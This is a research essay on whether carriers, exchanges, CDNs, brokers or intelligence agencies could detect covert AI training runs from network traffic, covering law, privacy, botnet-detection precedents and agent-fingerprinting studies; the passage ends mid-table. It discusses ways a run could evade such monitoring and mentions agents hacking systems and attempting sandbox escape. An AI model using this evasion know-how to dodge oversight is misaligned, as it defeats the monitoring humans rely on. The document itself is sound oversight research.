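Large carriers have the most direct access to backbone records. *Exploring Network-Wide Flow Data with Flowyager* (2020) describes data from one of the biggest international carriers, collected by 40 routers in 30 cities across four European countries and the United States. Two days of records took up about 25 terabytes. A carrier can search its own records, but they cover only the traffic that its customers and neighbouring networks send across its links.

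**Exchange points** carry traffic between many networks, but a lot of traffic can bypass them. Saidi and colleagues looked for their test devices' traffic at a major European exchange and found none. The home provider was not a member of the exchange and had private links to many cloud and content companies. Traffic between a laboratory's cloud host and a large search provider could bypass exchanges in the same way, so expecting to see 5% of a run's traffic at an exchange may be optimistic. Outside researchers also need an operator's agreement to use exchange data, and the available vantage points cover only a few regions, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025).

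CDNs cover a narrower part of the internet, but they can read requests to their customers' sites and don't depend on a carrier's sampled records.

**Commercial brokers** combine flow records from many networks. The best known is Team Cymru, a security company that sells a search tool called Augury. Augury draws on more than 550 collection points and adds at least 100 billion records a day, according to a letter from US Senator Ron Wyden quoted in *DOD Agencies Provided Access to “Petabytes” of Data* (2022), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. If all of the example run's traffic crossed those collection points and was sampled at 1 in 1,000, it would supply about one in every 430,000 new records.

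404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data* reports that the tool is marketed as covering more than 90% of the world's internet traffic and tracing activity through virtual private networks, which hide a user's address. The 90% figure describes breadth, and a tool could collect from networks that carry that much traffic while recording very few of the connections on them. Buying access may still be the easiest option for a government. In documents that 404 Media obtained, a US defence agency argued that buying access was cheaper than placing its own collectors around the world.

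Signals intelligence agencies can buy the same data, tap links themselves and order companies to help. They may be able to combine several vantage points in a way no company can. But governments keep their coverage secret, so outsiders can't judge how much of a training run the agencies would see.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets companies that offer communications services to the public share customer records, but not the content of messages, with private parties. They generally can't give those records to the government without legal process or an emergency. The usual court order for such records requires a link to a criminal investigation, and breaking a voluntary pause would not be a crime. Carriers and CDNs may record traffic to run and protect their services, but a new programme set up only to look for training runs would be hard to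 justify on those grounds. A private monitoring group could therefore be in a better legal position than a government agency, if the companies agreed to help and their contracts allowed it.

US agencies have avoided the restriction by buying data from brokers, which the Act generally doesn't cover unless they also provide communications services. In 2022 Senator Ron Wyden's office listed public contracts for internet metadata with US Cyber Command, the Army, the FBI and several other agencies. It also described a whistleblower's complaint that the Navy's investigative service was buying flow records and some communications content from Team Cymru.

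Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main US law on collecting foreign communications inside the country, let agencies order US companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court approved the current ones on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, so collection can continue until March 2027.

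Congress may renew the law before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, while Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

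Renewing Section 702 would make little difference to monitoring American laboratories. It never allowed agencies to target US persons, which include American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even when they operate abroad. Agencies could use it to target a foreign laboratory if they were seeking foreign intelligence that the court had authorised them to collect. Without renewal, they will generally need individual orders for this kind of collection inside the United States. For each order they must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which could be difficult with a privately owned company. Whether or not Section 702 is renewed, agencies can also collect foreign intelligence outside the country under Executive Order 12333.

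European Union law is stricter about the records themselves. The ePrivacy Directive requires carriers to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry a message, except for purposes such as billing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers IP addresses that can identify a person. It lets companies process such data to keep their networks secure, but CDNs, brokers and their customers would need another legal basis to search it for training runs. An address that belongs only to a company's server may fall outside the GDPR, but the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules also protect companies' communications.

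In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government may order carriers to run automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only when it faces a serious national security threat that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. A government could argue that secret frontier training is such a threat, but nobody has tested that argument. National law governs what intelligence agencies collect themselves. In 2018, for example, Germany's Federal Administrative Court dismissed DE-CIX's challenge to orders requiring it to give the foreign intelligence service access to traffic.

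The United Kingdom has similar privacy rules for carriers, CDNs and brokers, but gives its intelligence agencies broader powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a warrant for communications data in bulk if national security requires it and an independent judicial commissioner approves. Unlike Section 702, this power is not limited to foreign targets, so it could in principle cover a British laboratory. The agencies may search the data only for purposes listed in the warrant. They also need authorisation to keep large datasets, including purchased ones, that are mostly about people of no intelligence interest, so buying from brokers is less of a loophole than in the United States.

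### The privacy objection

Flow records contain no messages, but they show who contacted whom and when. In the smart-home experiment, Saidi and colleagues could tell from sampled records alone which lines used particular cameras, speakers or appliances. A system that searches the same records for training runs would have to process the traffic of millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. In the base-rate example, an agency that followed up every alarm would also investigate about 1,000 innocent sources to find nine training runs.

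Critics also worry about other uses of the data. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) objects that surveillance aimed at foreigners also captures Americans' communications. One person in the security industry told Vice that commercial sales of flow records could lead to a very dark place, but also said that Team Cymru's data helped security teams do valuable work. Another praised the company's "very strict protections on who can see it", though outsiders can't easily check those protections.

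Technical safeguards are easier to verify, but some of them would prevent the monitoring. DE-CIX's *Statistics* describes a service that does not process or store IP addresses and keeps traffic measurements for only seven days. Without addresses, nobody could link the traffic to a laboratory. Saidi and colleagues replaced home users' addresses with scrambled codes but kept the servers' addresses readable. That approach is better suited to monitoring laboratories, because their machines are more like the servers than the home users' devices.

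A carrier could run a narrower search by counting connections per minute from an agreed list of laboratory addresses and releasing only those counts, so that the monitor never received records about anyone else. The search would need a published list and an independent audit to stop the carrier or a government from quietly adding targets. It would also miss any run that used an address outside the list, including one whose traffic escaped through somebody else's machine.

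## What botnet detection has achieved with network flow records

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, routers or other devices under one controller. Botnets are the closest precedent for finding training runs from outside, because the hijacked devices, or bots, run the same software and so tend to act alike. Most bots also receive commands from a control server, which researchers can look for too. Researchers have searched flow records for botnets since at least 2007.

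### Grouping machines that behave alike

Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008), in *BotMiner*, built a detector that needs no prior knowledge of a particular botnet. It sits at the edge of a local network, where it can see every connection to the outside. It assumes that bots in the same botnet both communicate alike and misbehave alike, and it works like this:

1. A monitor records connections from inside machines to outside ones and ignores those to the most popular websites. The software then merges a day's connections between one machine and one outside address and port into a single item.
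2. For each item, the software works out four distributions: connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It divides each distribution into 13 ranges, which turns the item into a list of 52 numbers.
3. A clustering program groups items with similar numbers. The first pass uses only the mean and variance of each distribution, and the second uses all 52 numbers. Two machines can end up in the same cluster even if they contact different servers.
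4. A second monitor looks for scanning, spam, program downloads and attempted break-ins. The software groups machines that did the same thing, such as scanning the same ports.
5. The software compares the two sets of clusters and gives each machine a score.

If A is an activity cluster and C a communication cluster, and both contain the machine, that pair adds

w(A) × |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

to the machine's score, where w(A) is a weight for how serious the activity is. Suppose ten machines scanned the same ports, twelve communicate alike, and eight belong to both groups. The overlap is 8 out of 14, or 0.57. Machines also score for belonging to overlapping clusters of different activities, such as scanning and spam. Finally, the software sorts the suspects into botnets according to the clusters they share.

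Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007. To test their detector, BotMiner, they overlaid recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, on one day of that traffic. BotMiner found every bot in six of the botnets, 258 of 259 in another and three of four in the last. On the ten days without added bots, it wrongly flagged between 0 and 1% of the machines, many of them because they had downloaded programs from websites not on a list of popular ones.

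The ground truth was weaker than those figures suggest. Five of the botnets had only four bots each, which the researchers ran themselves. The recordings of the other three, which contained 354 of the 374 bots, did not show the bots' malicious activity, so the researchers assumed that the second monitor would have caught it. They had seen two of the three types of bot scanning or sending spam in separate runs. The experiment therefore tested only the communication half of the method for about 95% of the bots.

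Similar communication patterns alone are weak evidence of a botnet. On an ordinary day, the college's network produced between 1,673 and 4,958 clusters of similar communication, and the researchers believed none came from a botnet. BotMiner raised few false alarms because it also required suspicious activity. Its activity monitor had to inspect packets to find that activity, so flow records alone would not have been enough.

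### Finding control servers in sampled records

Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012), in *DISCLOSURE*, designed a system for the records that large carriers actually keep. It looks for control servers instead of bots, and it relies on three differences between control servers and ordinary ones:

- Connections to a control server tend to be short and similar in size, because the bots need only a few commands.
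- Bots return at similar intervals because they run the same program. They also keep trying a server that has gone offline, which people rarely do.
- Bots connect through the night, while most ordinary servers are busier by day.

The researchers trained Disclosure's classifier on labelled servers. A security company supplied 4,295 addresses of known control servers, and the benign examples came from rankings of the most popular websites. They tested the system on 18 days of complete records from a European university network and on 40 days from a large carrier that recorded 1 connection in 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Disclosure recognised 64.3% of the known control servers in the university data and 66.9% in the carrier's.

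Sampling therefore did surprisingly little damage, partly because the researchers left out servers with too few records. In the carrier's data, only 48,713 of 530,011 servers passed the minimum of 20 recorded connections. The system then searched those servers for control servers that nobody had labelled. Its results depended on how strict the researchers made it:

| False-positive rate on labelled servers | Servers flagged | Share of the 48,713 | Left after a reputation filter |
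|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4,937 | 10.1% | 1,516 |
| 0.5% | 3,166 | 6.5% | 688 |
| 0.3% | 1,958 | 4.0% | 271 |
| 0.0% | 960 | 2.0% | 91 |

If the 1% false-positive rate had held outside the labelled data, Disclosure would have flagged about 490 innocent servers. It flagged 4,937 servers in total, so either the carrier's network contained thousands of unknown control servers or the real false-positive rate was several times higher. The second explanation seems more likely, because very popular websites are poor stand-ins for the small, obscure servers that make up much of the internet.

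The reputation filter removed servers in networks with little history of hosting malware. At the strictest setting, which had produced no false alarms on labelled data, it left 91 servers from the carrier and 20 from the university network. The researchers checked all 111 by hand, and web searches linked only 36 of them, about a third, to malware. About ten looked legitimate, and most of the rest no longer responded.

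More detailed records allow better results. *CoCoSpot* recognised more than 88% of control connections from over 20 botnets, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, even when the bots encrypted their messages. But it compares the lengths of successive messages, and ordinary flow records contain only totals.

### Why good test results may not last

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had warned of this kind of gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which asked why anomaly detectors were common in research but rare in practice. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen, but an anomaly detector has to recognise new kinds of attack. Normal traffic also varies so much that harmless events often look unusual and set off false alarms, each of which takes up an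 analyst's time. Researchers have few realistic data sets for finding these problems before a system goes into use.

Unusual traffic can also be harmless. Some of the benign servers that Disclosure flagged were probably broken, and their clients kept sending the same data at regular intervals without getting an answer.

Sommer and Paxson recommended giving machine learning narrow tasks and making sure that its users understand why it works. Disclosure partly follows that advice. Bilge and colleagues accept that earlier detectors often learned accidental details of their training data, such as which port a piece of malware used. They tried to choose features that follow from how a botnet operates, and they trained on examples of both malicious and benign servers. Including malicious examples answers the objection about never having seen an attack, but the jump from 1% to 10% suggests that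 it doesn't solve the problem of varied normal traffic.

Another reply is to treat an alarm as a lead for an analyst. A detector can then be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided the analyst has another way to check its alarms. The large botnets of 2025 and 2026 are a good test of this approach.

### How researchers traced Kimwolf and KadNap

Lumen (2026), a US backbone carrier that also sells security services, describes how its researchers discovered Kimwolf, a botnet that floods targets with traffic. They were already watching the control servers of an older botnet, Aisuru. One of them had followed Aisuru for more than a year, according to CyberScoop. In September 2025, the number of bots contacting those servers rose from 50,000 to 200,000 a day (Paganini, 2026, *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*).

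Lumen then used flow records to find more of the operators' infrastructure. Several Aisuru control servers exchanged traffic with the same machine behind them, and Lumen followed that machine's other connections. To find out what was changing, the analysts had to download malware from the servers. A version they downloaded a few hours later contacted different control domains. This first sign that Kimwolf was a separate botnet came in early October, about a month after the surge.

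Over four months Lumen blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to the two botnets. Nobody had publicly identified most of them, so the flow records exposed servers that existing blocklists lacked. But the operators usually recovered within hours, sometimes within minutes.

Kimwolf was also easy to see in domain-name data. XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN, received a sample of the malware from a partner on 24 October 2025, according to its report *Kimwolf Exposed*. The sample's control domain already ranked second in Cloudflare's list of the world's most popular domains, and a week later it overtook Google. Anyone could have noticed an obscure domain ranked so high, but XLab learned its purpose from the malware. XLab later took control of one of the domains and saw about 2.7 million addresses contact it in three days. From this it estimated that Kimwolf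 had infected more than 1.8 million devices. According to Turing's *Kimwolf's claws loom over 1.8 million firewalled Android devices worldwide*, XLab published the first detailed analysis about two months after the domain's rise.

The discovery of KadNap, a smaller botnet, is the best recent evidence that flow records can help find botnets. In early August 2025, Lumen used an algorithm for finding new botnets and detected more than 10,000 Asus routers communicating with the same set of servers. Its researchers then found a malicious file and learned from it how the routers joined the botnet. They learned the botnet's purpose only when another company, Spur, linked the servers to a service that sells access to hijacked devices. Lumen published its findings in March 2026, seven months after the first alert, although it says it had protected its own customers since August.

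In each of these discoveries, traffic data gave an early sign of the botnet or its size, but researchers needed malware, a captured domain or a partner's records to explain what they had found.

Lumen started with a few known control servers for Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords, and found more. It looked for patterns in the certificates that the servers present when they set up an encrypted connection. Flow records showed that these servers contacted another server behind them, which led Lumen to more control servers with new certificate patterns. Lumen tracked roughly 200 control servers a day and estimates that the rest of the industry knew of about a fifth of them.

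Researchers can learn even more by receiving a botnet's commands directly. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that the security company Bitsight began doing this in February 2026 and logged 66,596 attack commands. On 19 March the US Justice Department, with Germany and Canada, seized servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The commands Bitsight received fell from 686 to zero overnight. Bitsight saw the operators announce 123 new control addresses in the week of 24 March, but it received no more commands until it obtained a new malware sample on 15 April. After that, Aisuru averaged 521 attack commands a day, about a third of its earlier rate.

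A quiet period can therefore mean that an operation has stopped or that the observer can no longer see it. Lumen's 2026 report describes Kimwolf as no longer active, but Bitsight recorded it trying to infect more devices in July.

### Random timing and hidden controllers

Botnet operators can disguise the regular contact that detectors look for, most simply by making each bot wait a random time before it contacts the server. The bots in one botnet in the BotMiner experiment waited up to ten minutes, and the software still found all four of them. Random delays hide an individual bot's rhythm, but bots that draw their delays from the same range will have similar distributions of delays. Gu and colleagues add that such randomness may itself look suspicious, because ordinary users' traffic may not have it.

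Bilge and colleagues tested whether their detector, Disclosure, could recognise disguised control servers, using records of 600 artificial ones. Bots contacted half of the servers at random intervals of between a minute and an hour, with every interval in that range equally likely. They contacted the other half at random intervals that imitated the timing of visits to ordinary servers. All the bots also varied the size of their messages. Disclosure recognised all 600 servers, but its training data included other servers from the same two artificial families. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to recognise a disguise if it is trained on examples of it.

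Adding the artificial botnets also helped Disclosure detect some real botnets that it had missed. It had apparently missed them because they behaved irregularly, but the researchers do not say how many there were. A bot that closely copied an ordinary user's traffic would be even harder to detect, and Gu and colleagues accept that this limits every detector that relies on traffic.

Operators can also have bots pass commands to each other instead of using a central server. BotMiner can still group these bots because their contacts with one another look alike. It found all 95 bots in the two peer-to-peer botnets it was tested on, though the caveat about assumed activity applies. Disclosure looks for servers, so it would find much less.

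Many botnets that look decentralised still depend on a few machines. KadNap's bots look up their control servers through a peer-to-peer system, which hides the servers' addresses from defenders and mixes the lookups with legitimate file-sharing traffic. But the bots then connect to the servers directly, and the botnet uses only three or four servers at a time. The malware samples that Lumen studied always contacted the same two machines before reaching the servers.

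According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, newer versions of the Kimwolf botnet look up their control servers in records on the Ethereum blockchain. No domain registrar can suspend those records, so the botnet is harder to shut down. It may not be much harder to detect, because the bots still have to connect to the control servers.

### How far the comparison holds for training runs

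Training runs should produce enough traffic for a system like Disclosure. Suppose the example run sends its 81,920 requests every ten minutes from 50 addresses, each request opens its own connection, and 5% of the connections cross a carrier's links. If the carrier records 1 connection in 10,000, each address leaves about 47 records in 40 days, well above Disclosure's minimum of 20. But those records would have less in common than a botnet's.

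Disclosure looks for one server with many similar visitors, while a training run has a few machines visiting thousands of sites. An observer could group the records by source instead, but web pages vary in size much more than a botnet's commands do. The lack of a daily rhythm would still be a clue, although crawlers also lack one.

BotMiner would also miss a run that sent everything through one gateway, because it discards activity clusters that contain only one machine. Its filter for popular websites could remove many of an agent's searches, though BotMiner can work without that filter. A run that used residential proxies, which relay requests through home connections, would look more like a botnet, because many unrelated addresses would start to behave alike.

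A more serious problem is that training agents usually do nothing malicious. BotMiner could ignore thousands of innocent clusters because few of their members were also scanning or sending spam. A training agent mostly searches the web and reads pages, as customers' agents do. Some agents broke into other systems in 2026, and a detector could reasonably look for that, but it would find misbehaving agents whether or not they were in training.

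Observers also have few examples to learn from. Bilge and colleagues had 2,000 known control servers in the carrier's data alone, whereas outsiders know of only a handful of leaks from frontier laboratories. A sensible first experiment would be to run a published recipe such as DeepResearcher's and record its traffic, much as Gu and colleagues ran their own bots. But a detector trained on small academic runs might fail on frontier runs for the same reason that Disclosure did worse outside its labelled data. Outsiders also could not check an alarm by capturing the software and running it, as botnet researchers do, because a laboratory's training software normally stays on its own machines.

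Following connections from a known server may be the most useful technique to borrow. If an earlier leak had linked a gateway to a particular laboratory, a carrier could look for other machines that exchange traffic with that gateway. This would work best if only that laboratory used the gateway. A connection to a commercial search provider would be weak evidence, because the provider has many other customers.

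Random delays would hurt a laboratory more than a botnet operator. A bot can wait an hour for its next command without much harm. In the example run, a random delay of up to ten minutes before each of a rollout's 20 calls would add 100 minutes on average, and a synchronised run's expensive chips would stand idle for most of that time. But asynchronous training can remove the rhythm without leaving the chips idle.

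The most important difference from a training run is that a botnet has to use the public internet. Its operators need to reach devices in other people's homes and offices, so Kimwolf's operators kept replacing the servers that Lumen blocked. A laboratory that learned of the monitoring could switch its agents to stored web pages and continue training.

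## Experiments on recognising AI agents from their traffic

Unlike botnet researchers, people who study AI agents mostly have to create their own examples by running agents on set tasks and recording the traffic. Five such studies from 2025 and 2026 report good scores for recognising agents, some of them perfect. But none recorded a training run, and the perfect scores depend on details that a carrier never sees.

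### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, direction or timing. A chatbot, for example, sends its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, often as soon as it produces them. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the lengths of the tokens, and an eavesdropper can reconstruct some of the text. Providers now combine tokens and pad packets to standard sizes. As Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, these measures mostly defeat attacks that rely on packet sizes. They don't hide a long pause or a large download.

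Connection settings are also visible. When a visitor's software opens a secure connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. The list varies between programs, and tools such as JA4 condense it into a short code called a TLS fingerprint, after the encryption protocol. Many programs can share one fingerprint, so it usually identifies a type of software rather than an operator.

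An agent's traffic has a rhythm because the agent alternates between model calls and tool calls. Someone monitoring the internet connection of the computer that runs the agent might see a burst of traffic to the model's provider, a pause, a download from a website and then another burst to the provider. The website's operator sees only page requests with gaps between them. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) measured a median gap of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripted bots.

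An outside observer sees only half of this cycle in a training run, because the model calls stay in the data centre. Canale and Soulis describe a similar case on office computers, where an agent that uses a model on the same machine sends no model traffic over the network. A training run also mixes traffic from many agents. If the earlier example's 137 requests a second leave through one gateway, they are about 7 milliseconds apart on average. An observer would not see the three-second pauses in any single rollout without a way to separate the rollouts.

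### Experiments on the user's connection

Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify which AI agent someone is using. They tested it on 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, had automated browsers in Singapore send them, and captured every packet between the browsers and the internet. AgentPrint divided each recording into 1,800 time windows and counted the packets and bytes travelling in each direction in each window. A neural network then learned to match the resulting 7,200 numbers to a GPT.

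The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a detector's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. When there are several classes, researchers usually calculate F1 for each class and report the average, called macro F1. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentPrint scored 0.866 using all of the browser's connections and 0.824 using only the connection to ChatGPT. Guessing among 50 GPTs would score about 0.02. AgentPrint most easily recognised GPTs that ran code, created images or called unusual outside services, and it often confused GPTs that mostly produced text with one another.

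AgentPrint could also distinguish five kinds of activity, such as analysing a document or generating an image. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.924 for this in its main text but 0.889 in its appendix.

These scores are weak evidence that AgentPrint could find agents in general traffic. Every recording came from an AI agent, so the experiments didn't test whether AgentPrint could distinguish agents from people or crawlers. The researchers also assumed that the observer knew when a conversation began and that the user talked to one agent at a time. Because GPTs run their tools on OpenAI's servers, the recordings don't include the agents' own requests to other websites, the kind that might leak from a training run.

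Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, came closer by recording traffic on the machine that ran the agent. They used five combinations of agent software and model, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code with three models. The agents completed 3,114 sessions across 20 tasks, which the researchers grouped into five scenarios: coding and data work, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse. The researchers then tested 13 existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic, which could use packet sizes, directions and timing, but not network addresses.

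All 13 methods were at least 90% accurate at telling misuse from legitimate work, but a program that always answered "legitimate" would also have been 90% accurate, because only 20 of the 209 test sessions involved misuse. Seven methods found fewer than half of the misuse sessions, and the weakest found three. Four methods caught nearly every attack on a test website but none of the sessions in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. The website attacks produced distinctive network traffic, while the other two kinds of misuse looked much like ordinary coding because only the content of the code was malicious.

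The same problem would affect a search for training runs, since a weight update adds nothing to the agent's web traffic.

Recognising the scenario was harder, with accuracies from 43% to 73%. Always choosing the most common scenario would have been right about a third of the time. The methods often confused general questions with scientific ones, since both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

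In the test most relevant to training runs, Li and colleagues removed the model calls and retrained eight of the methods on the remaining traffic. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on average, to between 39% and 63%, so tool traffic alone carries some information about what an agent is doing. This test may still overstate or understate how well the methods would work on training runs. Claude Code passes its web searches to the model's provider, so removing the model calls also removed those searches, whereas a training run might send its searches over the internet.

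Eight methods also classified single steps within a session, such as a search or a page fetch, into 47 types, with 36–46% accuracy. About a quarter of the steps were searches, and most of the correct answers were for the most common types.

### Experiments on the website's side

A website can record much more than packet sizes. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with small interactive tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse moves over a panel. Six agents each visited it 30 times: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. For comparison, the researchers recruited 30 people and ran three conventional crawlers 30 times each. They trained the same type of classifier on four sets of features and tested it on visits not used in training.

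The crawlers were very easy to recognise, which raised the average scores. The last column below averages the published scores for the six agents and people, without the crawlers.

| Features | Macro F1, including crawlers | Average F1, agents and people only |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Connection settings | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| HTTP headers (details sent with each request) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
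| Mouse, keyboard and page events | Not applicable | 1.00 |

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connection settings and headers, and classifiers that used only those features never identified Gemini correctly. Mouse movements and keystrokes made the three agents identifiable. For example, they moved the mouse and typed one character at a time, while Skyvern inserted text into a form without keystrokes.

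Some of the connection features probably identify the computer rather than the agent. The clearest difference was the preferred order of encryption methods, which in Chromium-based browsers depends on whether the machine has hardware support for one of them, so the same agent could look different on another computer. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, to protect their privacy, and a classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might reveal the source, the F1 for recognising people from connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

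In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) asked how few features a website needs to detect an agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. They took their human data from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and generated their bot data from statistical distributions.

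The researchers first trained four detectors to separate people from bots, then tested them on the agents. Three of the detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agents as human. The fourth, which used a method called XGBoost, classified all of them as bots. When they trained detectors with a third class for agents, every version recognised every agent in the test data.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the two-class design. But the training data also differed. The two-class detectors were trained without any examples of agents, while the three-class detectors were trained on about 700 sessions from the same Claude set-up. The researchers accept that a two-class detector would also catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The lack of agent examples therefore seems to matter more than the lack of a third class, although a third class is useful to a website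 that wants to treat agents and bots differently.

The detector needed only two features to catch every agent: how often the browser reported mouse movement and how much the length of clicks varied. It could still detect agents that replayed real people's mouse movements, because Playwright, the automation tool, doesn't produce the same stream of events as a physical mouse. Features the researchers had designed to capture the model's pauses were unnecessary. The detector was recognising the automation tool, and the researchers expect an agent controlling the mouse through the operating system to evade it.

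If detectors mainly recognise tools, they may struggle to tell an agent from a simple script that uses the same tool. Xu and Li tested this on a copy of a shopping website. Twelve people, three kinds of agent and six kinds of scripted bot made 720 visits in total, and some of the bots used agent tools to pass as agents. Agents and bots with the same tools had identical TLS fingerprints. But four classifiers that used 40 features of the browser, page events and timing averaged 95.8% accuracy on a shopping task they had not trained on. One made no mistakes, while two others each labelled about 13% of the bots as agents.

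This is the most encouraging of the five studies, because the classifiers could not succeed by recognising the tool alone. They might still have learned how particular scripts behave, since the same bots and agents appeared in both training and testing. Xu and Li also warn that a program can easily change its timing.

A website can also test its visitors with reading-comprehension challenges. Xu and Li wrote a set with a median length of about 820 words. Eight language models answered 96.5% of them correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A correct answer is good evidence that a language model is involved, but it doesn't show who runs the model or whether anyone is training it.

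### Which observers could use these features

The table sorts the features by three of the vantage points described earlier.

| Feature | Backbone carrier | CDN | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted, hourly activity, total volume | Yes, from samples | For its customers' sites | For its own site |
| Exact packet sizes and timing | Only with a full packet capture | Yes, for its customers' sites | Yes |
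| Connection settings | Only with a packet capture | Yes | Yes, unless a CDN handles the connection |
| HTTP headers and pages requested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | No | If it adds a script to the page | If the page runs a script |
| Traffic to a remote model | Yes, if it crosses the carrier's links | Only if it serves the model's provider | No |

The features that gave perfect scores are in the fifth row, which a carrier can't collect. CDNs can, and Xu and Li mention a Cloudflare system that analyses visitors' interactions throughout a session. But many training runs wouldn't produce any such interactions, because the recipes described earlier often fetch pages through a tool server or a company such as Jina, without a mouse or keyboard. The crawlers in Kang and colleagues' experiment produced no page events either, because they didn't run the scripts that record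 them. If Jina fetches the page, the website also receives Jina's connection settings instead of the laboratory's.

Computer-use agents, which operate a browser as a person would, are the main exception. A laboratory that trained one on live websites would give those sites far more evidence for recognising the agent.

None of the five studies tested its methods on sampled traffic, but Li and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. Their sessions on general questions averaged about 16 megabytes, or about 11,000 full-size packets, spread over 88 connections. Sampling 1 in 1,000 packets would capture about 11, so most of the connections would leave no record. Sampling 1 in 10,000 would capture about one. If the packets were smaller, a sample would include somewhat more of them, but still far too few to fill AgentPrint's 1,800 time windows or to show the order in which an agent searched and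 read.

An observer could also almost never measure the time between requests. With 1-in-1,000 packet sampling, the chance that two consecutive 20-packet connections both leave a record is about 0.04%. Ordinary flow records don't include connection settings.

A carrier could still estimate features that build up over days, such as how active an address is at each hour, how much data it receives and which large services it contacts. Disclosure used these features to find botnet control servers, but none of the agent studies tested them on their own. A carrier that captured every packet on a link near a laboratory could use many more features, and perhaps methods like AgentPrint's. But it would first have to separate the traffic of different rollouts, and sampled records would not help with that.

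### New agents, new versions and rare cases

A laboratory's training run always involves a model whose traffic outsiders have not recorded, and the model often uses private tools. Results on unfamiliar agents therefore matter more than the main scores, but the studies report few such results.

| Study | What was new in the test | What stayed the same | Mix in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 166 other GPTs, in one version of the test | The 50 target GPTs and the platform | Mostly target GPTs |
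| Li and colleagues | Sessions only | Agents, models and tasks | 189 legitimate, 20 misuse |
| Kang and colleagues | Visits only | Agents, versions and website | 30 visits per class |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Disguised mouse movements | Model and automation tool | About 154 sessions per class |
| Xu and Li | Task and people | Agents and bots | 24 human, 360 bot, 216 agent visits |

Adding the 166 other GPTs lowered AgentPrint's F1 only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848 with all connections. But this tested whether AgentPrint could tell that these GPTs were not among its 50 targets, not whether it could recognise an unfamiliar program as an AI agent. All the GPTs also ran on the same platform.

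None of the five studies tested a detector on a later version of the same agent. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change, and say it will need regular updates. The problem would be greater in a training run, where the model changes at every step. But the model's tools may stay the same for weeks, so a detector that recognises the tool, as Choudhary and colleagues' does, might keep working throughout a run. It would also flag every other program that used the tool.

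The tests also contained far more agents than ordinary traffic does. In Li and colleagues' test, the Deep Fingerprinting method found 17 of the 20 misuse sessions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 legitimate ones, so 89% of its alarms were right. If only one session in 1,000 involved misuse, about 7% of its alarms would be right at the same detection and error rates.

Perfect scores on small samples leave similar doubts. Kang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of people would still have about a one-in-five chance of doing that. Thirty people are also too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean that about half the visits flagged were human on a website with 100 human visits for every agent visit.

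### What an experiment on a training run would measure

In the first experiment suggested earlier, running a published training recipe on the live web, researchers would need to log the exact time of every weight update. They could capture all the traffic at the gateway, then thin out a copy to imitate a carrier's records. A cooperating search provider and a few test websites could record the requests they receive from the same run.

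The choice of comparison traffic would matter most. Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation for a detector's success:

| Comparison | What the detector must recognise to tell it apart |
|---|---|
| The same model, tasks and software with the weights frozen | Training, rather than a batch of agent tasks |
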